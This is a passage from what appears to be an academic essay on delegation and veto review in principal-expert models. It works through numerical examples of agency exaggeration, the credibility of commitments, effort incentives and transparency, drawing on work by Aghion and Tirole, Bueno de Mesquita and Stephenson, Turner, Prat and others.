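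The harm also requires that the principal can't tell the states apart. If it knew the state, it would never accept a policy that was worse for it than the default. It would veto a truthful proposal only when the default was better, so any substitute it accepted would also be better than the truthful proposal. Review can leave the principal worse off only if the principal accepts a proposal it would reject if it knew the state, or rejects one it would accept. These mistakes happen because the expert makes the same proposal in different states.

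This is why a compromise makes such a difference. Suppose the expert in the first example can also propose 0.8. It does so in state 1, the principal recognizes the state, and the expected loss is 0.34. The veto now lowers the principal's expected loss by 0.02, as the principal hoped when it took the expert's proposals as fixed, whereas without the extra option it raises the loss by 0.085. One would want to know how finely a department can adjust its rules before concluding that a court should give up review.

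In a two-project example from the pandering model of Che and his co-authors, the principal also does better without the veto. An expert who is free to choose always picks the better project, and the principal gets 6 on average. If the principal can veto the proposal and take a default worth 5.2, the expert panders and the principal's average falls to 5.75. This is still more than the 5.2 the principal would get by ignoring the expert.

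The veto does harm here for a slightly different reason. Under full delegation the principal can never use its default, but it is still better off because it avoids both the bad recommendations and the rejections of good ones. Once the default is worth more than 6, the principal should simply take it.

### Alignment, uncertainty and importance

The three-state model differs from Patty and Turner's, so it can't confirm their results, but it is simple enough to vary each of their three factors in turn.

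This example varies alignment, measured by the expert's bias, and keeps the largest state at 1.5 and the probabilities at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Up to a bias of 0.5, the expert proposes truthfully and the veto makes no difference. Just above 0.5, the expert starts to exaggerate, and the principal is immediately about 0.075 worse off under review than under full delegation. This gap grows to 0.09 at a bias of 0.65. Beyond that, the principal begins to veto, and the gap shrinks until it disappears at a bias of about 0.71. At higher biases, the principal is better off under review.

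So the veto hurts the principal when the expert is moderately biased, enough to fear a veto but not so much that the principal would rather do without the expert. In this model, the principal should review its least trustworthy experts or not consult them at all. It should give up the veto over experts whose advice it would follow as a whole, even though it would prefer to accept only parts of it.

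With the bias still at 0.6 and the probability of state 0 still at 0.5, the effect of uncertainty depends on how the other half is divided between states 1 and 1.5. If state 1 is impossible, the expert has nothing to exaggerate and the veto is harmless. As state 1 becomes more likely, the harm from review rises, peaking at about 0.13 when state 1 has probability 0.15. At that point, three in ten proposals of 1.5 are exaggerations, and if the share were any higher the principal would no longer accept every such proposal. The harm then falls, reaching zero when state 1 has a probability of about 0.35. In the model, review is harmful because the principal is unsure whether a request for the strictest rule is justified, and general ignorance about the policy isn't enough.

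The size of the largest state has a more abrupt effect. With a bias of 0.6 and the original probabilities, review leaves the principal worse off by nearly 0.22 when the largest state is just under 2. Just above 2, the expert switches from exaggeration to appeasement, and review leaves the principal better off by 0.02. A principal that is slightly mistaken about the strictest rule on offer could therefore be wrong about whether its veto helps.

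Importance is harder to represent, because doubling every policy loss doubles both the harm from review and everything it is compared with, so the best arrangement stays the same. Importance changes the ranking of arrangements only if something else is at stake whose value doesn't grow in proportion, such as the time it takes to read a proposal. This affects whether anyone will believe a promise not to use the veto.

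### Why a promise not to veto fails

In the first example, the principal would gain if it could bind itself to accept every proposal. But it can't, and once the expert has truthfully proposed 1, the principal loses less by vetoing (0.16) than by keeping its word (0.36).

A principal can sincerely promise to accept every proposal when full delegation is better for the principal on average. But the benefit comes from the expert's choice of proposal, which the expert has already made by the time the principal has to act. If the principal dislikes the proposed rule, accepting it no longer brings that benefit, and the principal can still block it.

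The expert may exaggerate even if it isn't sure the principal will break its promise. In state 1, exaggerating brings a certain loss of 0.25, while reporting honestly risks a veto. If the penalty for being overruled is 0.25, the expert will exaggerate when it thinks the chance of a veto is more than one in five. If the penalty is 0.75, that threshold falls to one in seven. So the expert will report honestly only if it is close to certain that the principal will keep its promise, and the larger the penalty, the more certain it has to be.

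The same problem arises within firms. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) start from the premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. A boss can still delegate informally, but only as long as respecting the arrangement is in the boss's interest. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) point out in *Relational Delegation* that employees who expect they might be overruled may act strategically, and the firm then wastes some of what they know.

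A principal that can rewrite proposals as well as reject them can also lose from being unable to give up that power. Alonso and Matouschek cite work by Dessein (2002), who compared a principal that commits to complete delegation with one that cannot commit to anything and chooses whatever policy it likes after hearing the expert. For a wide range of probability distributions, the principal that delegates does better.

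### What makes abstention credible

The most direct solution is for the legislature to exempt a class of rules from judicial review, so that the court no longer has a veto it must promise not to use. Gersen and Stephenson discuss related remedies for officials who distort their decisions to keep their jobs, including longer terms and delegation to an independent agency. Those remedies protect officials from dismissal but don't protect their decisions from a veto. An agency head with a job for life would still exaggerate if a court could strike down the right rule.

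A statute is credible only to the extent that it is hard to repeal. If the principal is the legislature, it could repeal the exemption when it dislikes a proposal. In the example, it would gain 0.2 by blocking a truthful proposal of 1, so the exemption holds if the trouble of repealing it outweighs that gain. Ordinary legislative delay may be enough to prevent repeal over a minor rule, but perhaps not over one that provokes a national argument.

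Statutes are also coarse. Suppose half of a department's decisions look like the exaggeration example and half like the appeasement example. Review makes the court worse off by 0.085 on each decision of the first kind and better off by 0.12 on each of the second. Exempting all of the department's decisions from review would leave the court slightly worse off, even though review is harmful in half of the cases. To exempt only the first kind, the legislature would have to identify in advance which rules a department could plausibly exaggerate, and legal categories may not match that distinction.

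A principal can also abstain from vetoing by not looking at proposals, which follows from Turner's analysis of an overseer that doesn't see their content. Such an overseer can't single out the proposal of 1, so it has to accept everything or veto everything. With effort held fixed, it accepts everything whenever full delegation is better than ignoring the expert. In the first example, its loss is 0.36 if it accepts and 0.52 if it vetoes. It doesn't need to promise to accept, because accepting is in its own interest. The expert has no reason to propose anything but the truth, because its proposal can't affect the decision. Turner concludes that an overseer can sometimes benefit from institutions that stop it from judging substance.

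This works only if the principal won't secretly read the proposals. If the expert is truthful, reading them would let the principal veto the occasional proposal of 1, for an average gain of 0.02. The principal will therefore leave them unread if the effort of reading one outweighs that gain. A small obstacle to reading can help the principal much more than it hurts, because it prevents exaggeration that would lose the principal 0.085.

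Lack of time or staff can be that obstacle. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and list overload and urgency among the factors that shift effective control to subordinates. An overworked court has the right to strike down the camera rule, but it may never find time to read the crash studies it needs to decide whether to do so.

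Suppose the principal can still read a random tenth of the proposals and accepts the rest unread. With a penalty of 0.25, the expert in state 1 still does better to propose 1 and risk review than to exaggerate. The principal's expected loss is then 0.358, very slightly less than under full delegation.

Overload has this effect only if unread proposals go through. If a proposal lapses unless somebody approves it, an overworked principal in practice ignores the expert, and its loss in the example rises to 0.52. Overload is also least dependable for the most important decisions. If a decision is ten times as important, a secret look is worth 0.2 instead of 0.02, and the principal will probably find time for one. An expert with an important proposal therefore has good reason to expect the principal to read it carefully, whatever the backlog.

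Reputation might work where time and staff don't. Alonso and Matouschek study a principal that deals with a long series of experts, each only once. After each decision, everyone learns what the state was. If the principal ever departs from its usual practice, later experts stop trusting it, so a principal that cares enough about future decisions will accept some that it dislikes.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for the veto game. By vetoing a truthful proposal of 1, the principal gains 0.2 now. If every later expert then exaggerates, the principal loses 0.085 on average in each later case. It keeps its promise not to veto only if it values each case at least 70 percent as much as the one before. In the original camera example, where exaggeration does more damage, 38 percent is enough. A reputation for deference is easiest to maintain where losing it would do the most harm, and hardest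 for a principal that is about to leave office or rarely hears from the expert.

Alonso and Matouschek also find that complete delegation is never the best rule for their principal. When the expert's bias is small, the principal usually does best by approving projects up to a certain size and choosing for itself above that. They note that many firms let division managers approve investments below a threshold but send larger ones to senior managers. Their principal can substitute its own project when it overrules an expert, which a court reviewing a rule can't do, so the result doesn't apply directly here. Still, the first example shows only that full delegation is better than review and better than ignoring the expert. A principal that could commit to a more selective rule might do better than under any of these three.

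The principal would also find it hard to build a reputation for deference. While experts are exaggerating, it receives only proposals of 0 and 1.5 and accepts them all, as would a principal that had sincerely decided never to use its veto. Only the response to a proposal of 1 would distinguish the two, and an expert that doubts the principal has no reason to propose 1. The court could therefore approve every rule for years without persuading the department that an honest proposal was safe.

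## Does the threat of a veto make the expert work harder or less?

In the camera example, the department already knows the state. A real department has to run crash studies and collect injury reports, and how much of this work it does depends partly on what it expects to happen to the resulting rule. If a veto discourages that work, it harms the principal beyond distorting the department's proposals, but if it makes the department work harder, it may be worth keeping despite the distortion.

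### Why the expert may stop looking

Aghion and Tirole give the classic account of how oversight discourages initiative. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority."

In the model, a principal and an expert choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some projects are so bad that nobody would pick one at random. The expert learns what every project is worth with probability e, which depends on its effort. The principal also investigates, and learns the same facts with probability E. If the principal learns them, it picks its own favourite, whatever the expert recommends. If only the expert learns them, the principal does best to approve the expert's recommendation, which gives the expert real authority. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

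The principal's favourite is worth B to the principal, and the expert's favourite is worth b to the expert. The expert's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, and the principal's favourite is worth βb to the expert. The fractions α and β measure how closely their interests match. The expert's payoff is then

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of its effort.

The expert's effort appears only in the second term, because the expert benefits from its knowledge only when the principal has none. The expert gains (1 − E)b per unit from a small increase in e, so it works less when the principal is more likely to overrule it. The principal gains (1 − αe)B per unit from raising E, so it investigates more when the expert makes little effort or has very different interests.

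As an example, let both favourites be worth 1 and let α and β be 0.75. The expert's effort costs 0.625e². The principal's effort costs 1.1E² normally and 2.3E² when the principal has too much else to do.

| | Principal learns the facts | Expert learns the facts | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal can overrule, normal workload | 25% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Principal can overrule, overloaded | 10% | 72% | 0.56 |
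| Full delegation, normal workload | 12.5% | 72.5% | 0.56 |

The principal ends up better off even though overload more than doubles the cost of its attention. It gets its favourite project less often, but the expert investigates more, and some project goes ahead 75 percent of the time instead of 70. The principal gains only if the expert's choices are reasonably good for it. If α were 0.25, the same overload would cut the principal's payoff from 0.30 to 0.24.

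A boss can't credibly promise to investigate less, just as they can't credibly promise not to veto, and Aghion and Tirole point out that a promise to play golf instead would be no more credible. Overloading the boss with subordinates does reduce investigation, because the boss's time really is scarce. They find that the best-run firm in their model always hires more subordinates than would be worthwhile if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. The last one hired takes up attention worth more than what they bring in, but the boss then supervises all the others less closely, and they show more initiative.

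The right to overrule can also affect what the expert shares. Suppose the expert already knows something that would make the principal's investigation easier. An expert with full delegation will share it, since the principal's knowledge is then only a backup. An expert who can be overruled will share it only if β is greater than e. In the example with a normal workload, e is 0.6, so an expert with a β of 0.75 would share the information and one with a β of 0.5 would withhold it.

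These results may not carry over to a veto. The principal here can replace the expert's project with its own, which a court can't do. In this model, a principal that could only say no would have no reason to, because it values the expert's favourite at least as much as having no project. A veto alone discourages investigation only if the expert might discover that it wants something the principal likes less than the default. That can happen with the cameras. A study showing that only large vehicles need them is worth less to the department if the court would strike down the resulting rule.

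Full delegation can, however, make the expert lazier. If the expert already knows of a project that suits it fairly well but harms the principal, it can choose that project without investigating anything. Aghion and Tirole reply that the principal should forbid that project in advance and delegate the rest, which seems right when the principal can identify the project.

### Why the expert may work harder

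In Aghion and Tirole's model, working harder doesn't protect the expert from being overruled, because that depends on what the principal happens to learn. A court that judges a rule partly by the work behind it gives the expert a reason to do more of that work. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) studies an overseer of this kind, whose only power is a veto.

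In the model, the expert is an agency that decides whether to propose a new rule and how much work to put into it. The court can see some of that work, such as hearings and written replies to objections, but not the rest, which might include informal consultation or the care that went into the science. Both kinds of work improve the rule, with diminishing returns, and both sides value a better rule. They disagree about how good the default is, and only the agency has to do the work. The court infers the amount of hidden work from the visible work, and accepts the rule if it expects the rule to be at least as good as the default.

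The model requires only general properties of quality and cost, so we can pick convenient formulas. Let quality be 4 times the sum of the square roots of visible and hidden effort, and let the agency's cost be half the square of its total effort. The default is worth 9 to the court and 4 to the agency.

| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Agency's cost | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
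| Full delegation | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Review | 2.45 | 0.47 | 9 | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Same quality with the cheapest mix | 1.27 | 1.27 | 9 | 3.20 | 5.80 |

Without review, the agency splits its effort evenly between work the court can see and work it can't, and produces a rule of quality 8, which the court would veto. To get a rule through, the agency has to do more of the visible work. Each extra hour gets harder as its total effort rises, so it cuts back on the hidden work. The court knows this and demands enough visible work to make up for it. The agency works nearly 50% more than it would without review, and the rule is better.

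But the agency puts in about a third more effort than that quality should require. Both the agency and the court would prefer a more even mix of visible and hidden work, and the agency would willingly disclose its hidden work if doing so took little effort. The court can't get that mix by asking for it, because it couldn't tell whether the agency had complied.

The threat works only over a limited range. If the default were worth 8 or less to the court, the agency's preferred rule would pass and review would change nothing. If the default were worth more than 4.74 to the agency, it would propose no rule and do no work. If it were worth 5 to the agency, for example, an evenly worked rule of quality 9.2 would give the agency 5.70 and also suit the court better than the default. But the agency can't prove that it has done the hidden half of the work, so both sides get the default.

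Even when the agency does comply, it does just enough to avoid a veto. The court gets 9, which is what the default was worth to it, instead of the 8 it would get under full delegation. If the court could commit to a stricter standard, it could raise the quality to about 9.23 before the agency gave up. It can't commit, because it has no reason to refuse a rule of quality 9 once the agency proposes one. Lack of commitment hurts the court here too, but by limiting its gain from review instead of turning that gain into a loss.

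Whether the public gains depends on which of the agency's faults is the real problem. If the agency shares the public's goals but is lazy, its extra effort is no burden to the public, and review raises the value of policy from 8 to 9. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that the public would then want a court more sceptical of new rules than the public is, as long as the agency doesn't give up.

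Now suppose the agency works hard enough but has the wrong goals. The public agrees with the court that the default is worth 9, and the agency's effort reduces the public's payoff by using tax money or taking time from other work. Full delegation then gives the public 6, review gives it 4.74, and a ban on new rules gives it 9. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because a rule that only just satisfies the court is exactly as good as the default before subtracting the effort of producing it. They find that in this case either leaving the agency alone or banning regulation is always at least as good as review.

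The results hold if the two kinds of work don't affect each other too strongly. If visible work made hidden work much more productive, for example, demanding more visible work could bring more of both. For anyone weighing effort against distorted proposals, a larger limitation is that the agency chooses only whether to propose a rule and how hard to work on it. It can't change what the rule says, so the model can't show whether the extra effort would make up for an exaggerated rule.

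### When a third party benefits from the conflict

Turner (2019), in *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias*, adds a third party that is affected by the agency's work but neither writes the rule nor reviews it. We can think of this party as a legislature that has delegated a policy to an agency and left a court to review it. The agency can invest in its capacity to make good policy. Turner finds that when review strengthens the incentive to invest, the legislature always benefits from an agency biased in the opposite direction from the court. The resulting policy can be of higher quality than the legislature could have obtained by monitoring the agency itself.

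Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model differs from Turner's, but the numbers above can illustrate it. Suppose the default is worth 6 to the legislature. If the legislature reviewed the rule, it would accept anything better than 6, so the agency would produce the quality it prefers, 8. If a court that values the default at 9 reviewed the rule instead, the same agency would produce a 9. The legislature benefits from the court's higher standard because it couldn't credibly threaten to reject an 8 itself.

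A court that values the default at 10 demands more work than this agency is willing to do, so the agency gives up and leaves the legislature with 6. A more zealous agency, which values the default at 0, would meet the court's demand because doing so leaves it with a payoff of about 0.4. The legislature then gets a rule of quality 10.

Turner suggests that a legislature choosing an agency head should consider who will review the agency's work, as well as whether the candidate shares its views. If the courts are hostile to regulation, an enthusiast for regulation may serve a moderate legislature better than another moderate would. This argument assumes that review is effective and that it encourages investment, so a legislature facing the problem Aghion and Tirole describe couldn't rely on it.

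### When both branches gain

Review can benefit more than one overseer even when nobody's effort is at stake. Wiseman's *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* models the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that has reviewed federal agencies' rules since 1981. In the model, the agency has no private knowledge. The executive has a stronger power than a veto because it can rewrite a rule as well as reject it, though the burden of rewriting grows with the size of the change.

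Suppose the legislature's ideal policy is 0, the agency's is 2 and the executive's is 3. With the cost parameter set to 1, an executive that steps in moves the rule halfway from the agency's proposal to its own ideal. If the executive is certain to step in, the agency proposes 1, and the executive moves the rule to 2, the agency's ideal. The executive loses 2, including the cost of the rewrite, but would have lost only 1 without the power of review.

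The outcome changes when nobody knows in advance which rules each branch's voters will care about. The executive steps in only on rules that matter to its own voters, so the agency has to propose a rule it would accept if the executive didn't step in. Suppose there is a 1/5 chance that both branches care, and otherwise only one does, with each equally likely. The agency proposes 1.73, and the executive changes this to 2.36 if it steps in. The losses below count only the rules that a branch cares about.

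| Chance that both branches care | Legislature, no review | Legislature, review | Executive, no review | Executive, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 1/5 | 2.40 | 2.31 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

When the executive leaves a rule alone, the legislature gets 1.73, which is closer to what it wants than the agency's own choice of 2. When the executive steps in, the legislature often doesn't care. Both branches therefore gain in the second row. In the first row, which uses the paper's own illustrative values, conflict is common enough that the legislature loses slightly. With these positions and costs, the legislature gains if the chance that both branches care is below about 27 percent. In general, it is more likely to gain when its views are close to the executive's and far from the agency's.

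Some evidence suggests that agencies do leave room for a reviewer's changes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration once proposed that workers with certain injuries should keep their full pay. White House reviewers cut the guarantee to 90 percent of take-home pay. According to Wiseman's paper, interviews with the agency's officials suggest they had never expected to implement full pay and had kept it in the draft so they would have something to give away.

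This result refutes the idea that review always hurts the overseers of a strategic agency. It supports the veto less strongly, because it disappears if the reviewer's cost is the same for every change, however small, and because the model has no default policy for a veto to restore.

### When the principal can pay for results

Unlike a court reviewing an agency, an employer can pay bonuses, and so may have less need for review. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an employer that can pay a worker for results and can also review the work partway through. The worker has no views about policy, and the only thing they know that the employer doesn't is how hard they are working. Output is effort plus random noise. In a review, the employer looks at the output so far and decides whether the work should continue, and on what terms.

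If there is no limit on pay, the employer can promise an enormous prize for a level of final output that someone who shirked would almost never reach. Even a hard worker rarely wins, but the prize is large enough to make the effort worthwhile. As the prize grows, the worker's expected pay falls towards the minimum needed to compensate for the effort, and the employer keeps nearly all of the surplus. A midterm review then adds nothing. Cetemen and colleagues show that once the maximum payment is high enough, a review at any date does harm, because it judges the worker on a shorter and noisier record.

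This changes when the maximum payment is low. The employer then has to set a target that a shirker will sometimes reach by luck, so it ends up paying a hard worker more than enough to compensate for the effort. A review lets the employer use this extra pay to motivate work before the review as well as after it. Someone with a good record at the review gets an easier target for the remaining work, someone with a poor record gets a harder one, and someone with a very poor record loses the job.

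In one example, the work lasts 1.5 units of time and effort costs 0.6 per unit. With a maximum payment of 2, a review at time 1.09 raises the employer's payoff from 0.195 to 0.239. With a maximum of 5, a review at any date lowers that payoff. The argument for huge prizes also holds only if exceptional results are almost conclusive evidence of effort. If a shirker could plausibly produce even the best results, the worker would keep some of the extra pay however large the prize was.

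An overseer that can't offer money has to motivate the expert with something else. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the agency's reward for its work is permission to go ahead with a rule it wants. A veto is therefore more useful over a public agency than over a contractor with a good bonus scheme. However, the employer in *Midterm Review* can also commit to its terms in advance, which a court usually can't.

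### What decides the direction

Where the expert works for the sake of the policy, its gain from a little more effort has two parts:

(chance that the policy passes) × (improvement in the policy) + (increase in that chance) × (value of passing it).

Under full delegation the chance is 1 and only the first part matters. Review can shrink the first part and add the second.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, review only discourages effort. The expert's chance of getting its way is 1 − E, which its own effort doesn't change, so review makes every discovery worth less to it. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, review encourages effort, because enough visible work raises the agency's chance of getting its way from 0 to 1. Turner's result about opposed biases applies where the encouragement is stronger than the discouragement. The worker in *Midterm Review* cares about pay instead of policy,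 and a large enough prize at the end gives the worker enough incentive without any review. Wiseman's agency does no work whether or not there is review, so its review has to be judged by the proposals alone.

The effect of a veto threat on the expert's effort therefore depends mainly on whether the expert's work affects the principal's decision. Aghion and Tirole similarly distinguish their model from models of monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those models, closer monitoring always improves behaviour because the expert can avoid punishment by behaving well.

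Most real reviewers veto partly over quality and partly for unrelated reasons. Suppose the court in the earlier example still demands a quality of 9, but may also strike down the rule for reasons unrelated to the agency's work, perhaps because the case comes before an unusually hostile judge. If the chance of this is one in twenty, the agency keeps working on the rule, with even more visible effort (2.63) and less hidden effort (0.39). If the chance is one in ten, the agency's expected payoff from working on the rule falls to about 3.6, below the 4 it gets from the default, so it stops.

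This matters for the three-state model, where the principal sometimes vetoes justified proposals along with exaggerated ones. An expert that had to work for its knowledge would face vetoes that honest work could not prevent. A natural remedy is to let the principal see the work.

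## Does it help the principal to see more?

A court could judge the department's rule only by the effort that went into it. Under this kind of procedural review, the expert in Turner's model proposes truthfully, as it does whenever the principal can't see its proposal. The distortions return under substantive review, where the principal sees both the effort and the proposal.

### Judging the work instead of the proposal

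The expert in this model chooses between high and low effort. High effort makes the policy more precise, which lowers both sides' losses by Δ, but the effort itself lowers the expert's payoff by κ. After a veto, the default takes effect with the lower precision, however hard the expert worked.

A principal that can't see the proposal has to decide on averages. If the expert worked hard, the principal accepts when

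Δ + pθ · θ(θ − 2β) ≥ p1(2β − 1).

If the expert didn't work hard, Δ drops out of the inequality, which leaves the comparison between full delegation and the default. When the inequality holds even without Δ, the principal accepts every proposal, and the expert works hard only if κ is at most Δ. When it fails even with Δ, the principal vetoes every proposal and the expert doesn't work hard. When it holds only with Δ, the principal accepts proposals only if the expert worked hard. The expert then works hard if κ is at most Δ + p1 + pθθ² + π, because an expert who didn't would get the default in every state and also incur the penalty.

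In one example, the largest state is 1.5, the bias is 0.6 and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.25, and high effort removes an imprecision of 0.1. Without effort, the principal slightly prefers the default to the expert's policies, but the gain in precision reverses that preference. Under substantive review, exaggeration is so common here that the principal vetoes some proposals of 1.5 even if the expert worked hard. Hard work therefore gains the expert little beyond the precision itself.

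| Cost of high effort | Effort under procedural review | Effort under substantive review | Principal's loss, procedural | Principal's loss, substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | High | High | 0.360 | 0.341 |
| 0.11 to 0.975 | High | Low | 0.360 | 0.425 |
| Above 0.975 | Low | Low | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Turner's proposition states that procedural review is always better for the principal in cases like this one, with θ below 2 and exaggeration too common to pass. The top row is a counterexample. The proof counts every exaggerated proposal as accepted, the error that also affects Turner's comparison with full delegation, and so it puts the loss in the top right cell at 0.70. (Turner's condition for effort would also put the boundary between the first two rows at 0.10. It leaves out that hard work makes vetoes a little rarer.)

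With the correct losses, procedural review is at least as good as substantive review when only procedural review makes the expert work. The two are equally good when the expert is idle under both, and either can be better when the expert works hard under both. Procedural review is therefore not always at least as good, but the principal can still gain from not judging substance because the expert then has more reason to work, and this is the part of the result that matters most for a court.

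When the largest state, θ, is above 2, the expert would appease the principal under substantive review, which helps the principal. Procedural review is then better for the principal only if it leads the expert to choose high effort instead of low and the resulting gain in precision, Δ, exceeds p1(2β − 1). Otherwise, the principal should read the proposal. For example, with θ = 3, a bias β of 0.8 and a probability p1 of 0.45 for state 1, the gain in precision has to be more than 0.27.

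These results assume that the principal sees all of the expert's effort. If the expert is an agency and the principal sees only its hearings and written replies, the agency will do too much of that work and neglect the rest, as in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model of visible and hidden effort.

Watching the expert investigate can even reduce what the principal learns. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a sender who can put effort into gathering evidence and then choose whether to disclose it. The receiver always does at least as well when the gathering is hidden. The sender would like to commit to learning nothing, and being watched makes this partly possible because the receiver can see that the sender hasn't looked. When gathering is hidden and takes little enough effort, the sender will look. Turner's principal can veto a rule because the expert was idle,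 which penalizes idleness. Without a penalty like this, watching may only help the expert commit to staying ignorant.

### When the expert cares about its reputation

The expert in Turner's model cares about the policy and about avoiding a veto. Officials also care about being thought competent, and this changes what the principal should want to see. Prat gives an example, easily adapted to the cameras, in which a decision loses all its value when the principal sees it.

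Suppose the roads need cameras with probability one half, and half of all officials are able. Able officials always recognize a need for cameras, but when there is no need, their evidence is pure noise. Other officials' evidence is pure noise in both cases. Officials don't know which kind they are, and they care only about the principal's estimate of their ability.

If the principal later learns only whether the decision was right, officials follow their evidence, and their decisions are right 62.5 percent of the time. A right decision raises the principal's estimate of the chance that an official is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's draft has 2/5 instead of 1/3, but the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 1/2.)

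Now let the principal see the decision too. If officials went on following their evidence, the principal would estimate the chance that they are able as follows:

| | Roads need cameras | Roads don't need cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Official requires cameras | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Official doesn't require them | 0 | 1/2 |

Requiring cameras never makes an official look worse than not requiring them, and it makes the official look much better if the need turns out to be real. So an official would require them even when the evidence points against them. Prat finds no equilibrium in which the evidence affects the decision. Decisions are right only half the time, and the principal learns nothing about which officials are able.

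Seeing the decision does more harm when ability helps officials recognize one kind of case much more than the other. If able officials also recognized at least three quarters of the cases in which the roads don't need cameras, officials would follow their evidence even when watched. The principal would then gain from seeing the decision, because it would get the same decisions and learn more about the people making them. Prat shows that the principal should avoid seeing the decision only when one kind of evidence is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. But that is also when the principal has most to learn by looking once the decision is made, so it would be tempted to break a promise not to look, just as it would be tempted to break a promise not to veto.

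Prat's results do not require officials to be completely ignorant of their own ability. In an earlier version of the model, officials know something about it, which weakens their incentive to conform but does not remove it.

### What seeing the consequences adds

Fear of failure keeps an official from simply choosing whatever looks clever. Suppose able officials recognize 80 percent of the cases in which the roads don't need cameras, and everything else in the example stays the same. If the principal sees the decision but not its consequences, requiring cameras still looks better, so every official requires them. If the principal also sees the consequences, an official with evidence against cameras can expect an estimate of 0.44 by following it and only 0.39 by going against it. Officials then follow their evidence, and decisions are right 70 percent of the time.

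Prat infers that governments shouldn't reveal decisions before people can judge the results, and notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom-of-information law, withholds documents about a decision until officials implement it. But a court with a veto reads the camera rule long before there are accident figures, so an official whose career depends on the court's opinion faces the kind of scrutiny that most encourages conformity. Federal judges don't usually decide whether regulators keep their jobs, so the problem is probably more serious inside a department, where the person with the veto may also decide on promotions.

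In Prat's model the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that seeing consequences can hurt the principal when one mistake is worse than the other. An official who expects the principal to check the outcome wants to be right as often as possible, even if that means risking the worse mistake.

Suppose an official's evidence implies a 30 percent chance of a serious hazard. The principal loses 10 if a hazard is missed and 1 if a rule is needless. The principal therefore wants the rule, which has an expected loss of 0.7, compared with 3 for doing nothing. But an official who wants to be proved right will report no hazard, because that is more likely to be correct. The principal would do better if the official expected less checking, or if officials were judged by the size of their mistakes. Safety regulation often involves losses like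 these, so Prat's more favourable result about consequences is a poor guide there.

Fox and Van Weelden also find that when one state is likely enough in advance, the principal should see either the action or its consequences, but never both. If seeing the consequences helps at all, it helps more when the action stays hidden.

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that neither model includes effort. In older models of career concerns, the agent works harder the more the principal sees. A principal that chooses not to see decisions so that they will be honest may therefore get less effort. The paper also finds that transparency can harm a committee's deliberations. Members vote for what the group's combined evidence supports when votes are secret, but when votes are public, each member follows their own original evidence, even if the discussion has persuaded them that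 it was wrong.

### Following the principal's opinion

Experts can also distort their decisions because the principal already has a view. Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering and count it as a form of over-accountability. Pandering has a different cause in the project-selection model of Che and his co-authors, where the expert wants approval for a project and has no reputation to protect.

In their example, voters believe that regulation is the right policy with probability 0.6. Half of politicians always know the right policy, and the rest have evidence that is correct 75 percent of the time. If all politicians did what they thought was right, the well-informed ones would regulate 60 percent of the time and the others 55 percent. Voters who saw a politician regulate would then raise their estimate of the chance that the politician was well informed from 50 to 52 percent, and those who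 saw a politician decline to regulate would lower it to 47 percent.

So a less-informed politician with evidence against regulation has a reason to regulate anyway, because disagreeing with the voters looks like a mistake. The voters would want the politician to follow the evidence, since it is right two times in three. They favor regulation only because they reasonably guess that it would serve them, and in this case the guess is probably wrong.

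In the example, this does little harm to decisions. Less-informed politicians gain nothing from further pandering once they regulate as often as well-informed ones, which happens when they ignore one in nine of their signals against regulation. The share of right decisions falls only from 87.5 to 86.7 percent. The larger loss is that voters can no longer tell the two kinds of politician apart, so elections stop selecting the better-informed ones.

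The pressure doesn't always favour the popular choice. Gersen and Stephenson also describe "posturing", in which officials take bold and unusual action because people expect it of someone with special knowledge. A principal therefore can't correct for over-accountability just by assuming that its experts agree with it too often.

One remedy is to show the principal less about what officials decide and more about how well their decisions turn out. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a newspaper that assesses a policy also reports who adopted it. Partial information about results is also risky, because if voters see a policy's short-term effects but not its long-term ones, officials have a reason to choose whatever looks good soonest.

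Another remedy is a second opinion, but a veto can interfere with it. Gersen and Stephenson imagine a president who nationalizes an industry in wartime and is right 80 percent of the time. An independent observer's assessment is right 60 percent of the time. If the observer is a newspaper, it has no reason to hold back. Its endorsement raises the chance that the president was right from 80 to 86 percent, and its criticism lowers it to 73 percent.

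A sensible court with the same evidence and the power to strike down the decision would uphold it even when its own assessment is unfavourable, because the president is still right with probability 73 percent. Since the court upholds every such decision, voters learn nothing from its approval. It would use its veto only if its assessments were more reliable than the president's. Until then, voters learn more from an observer with no power. Gersen and Stephenson suggest that courts could preserve some of the lost information by stating when they are deferring and when they agree.

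### Who should learn of a veto?

Everyone who hears of a veto also learns something about the expert. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) studies an adviser who wants the same projects as the organization but also worries about what the outside market thinks of their ability. A failed project is publicly linked to the adviser, but nobody sees a good project that the adviser never proposed.

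In the paper's numerical example, half of all advisers are able, and the organization and the adviser agree that a risky project is worth trying if it has at least a 50 percent chance of success. Left alone, the adviser recommends one only if its chance is above about 52.5 percent. The organization can pay the adviser to be bolder, and its best compromise between boldness and expense is a threshold of about 51 percent.

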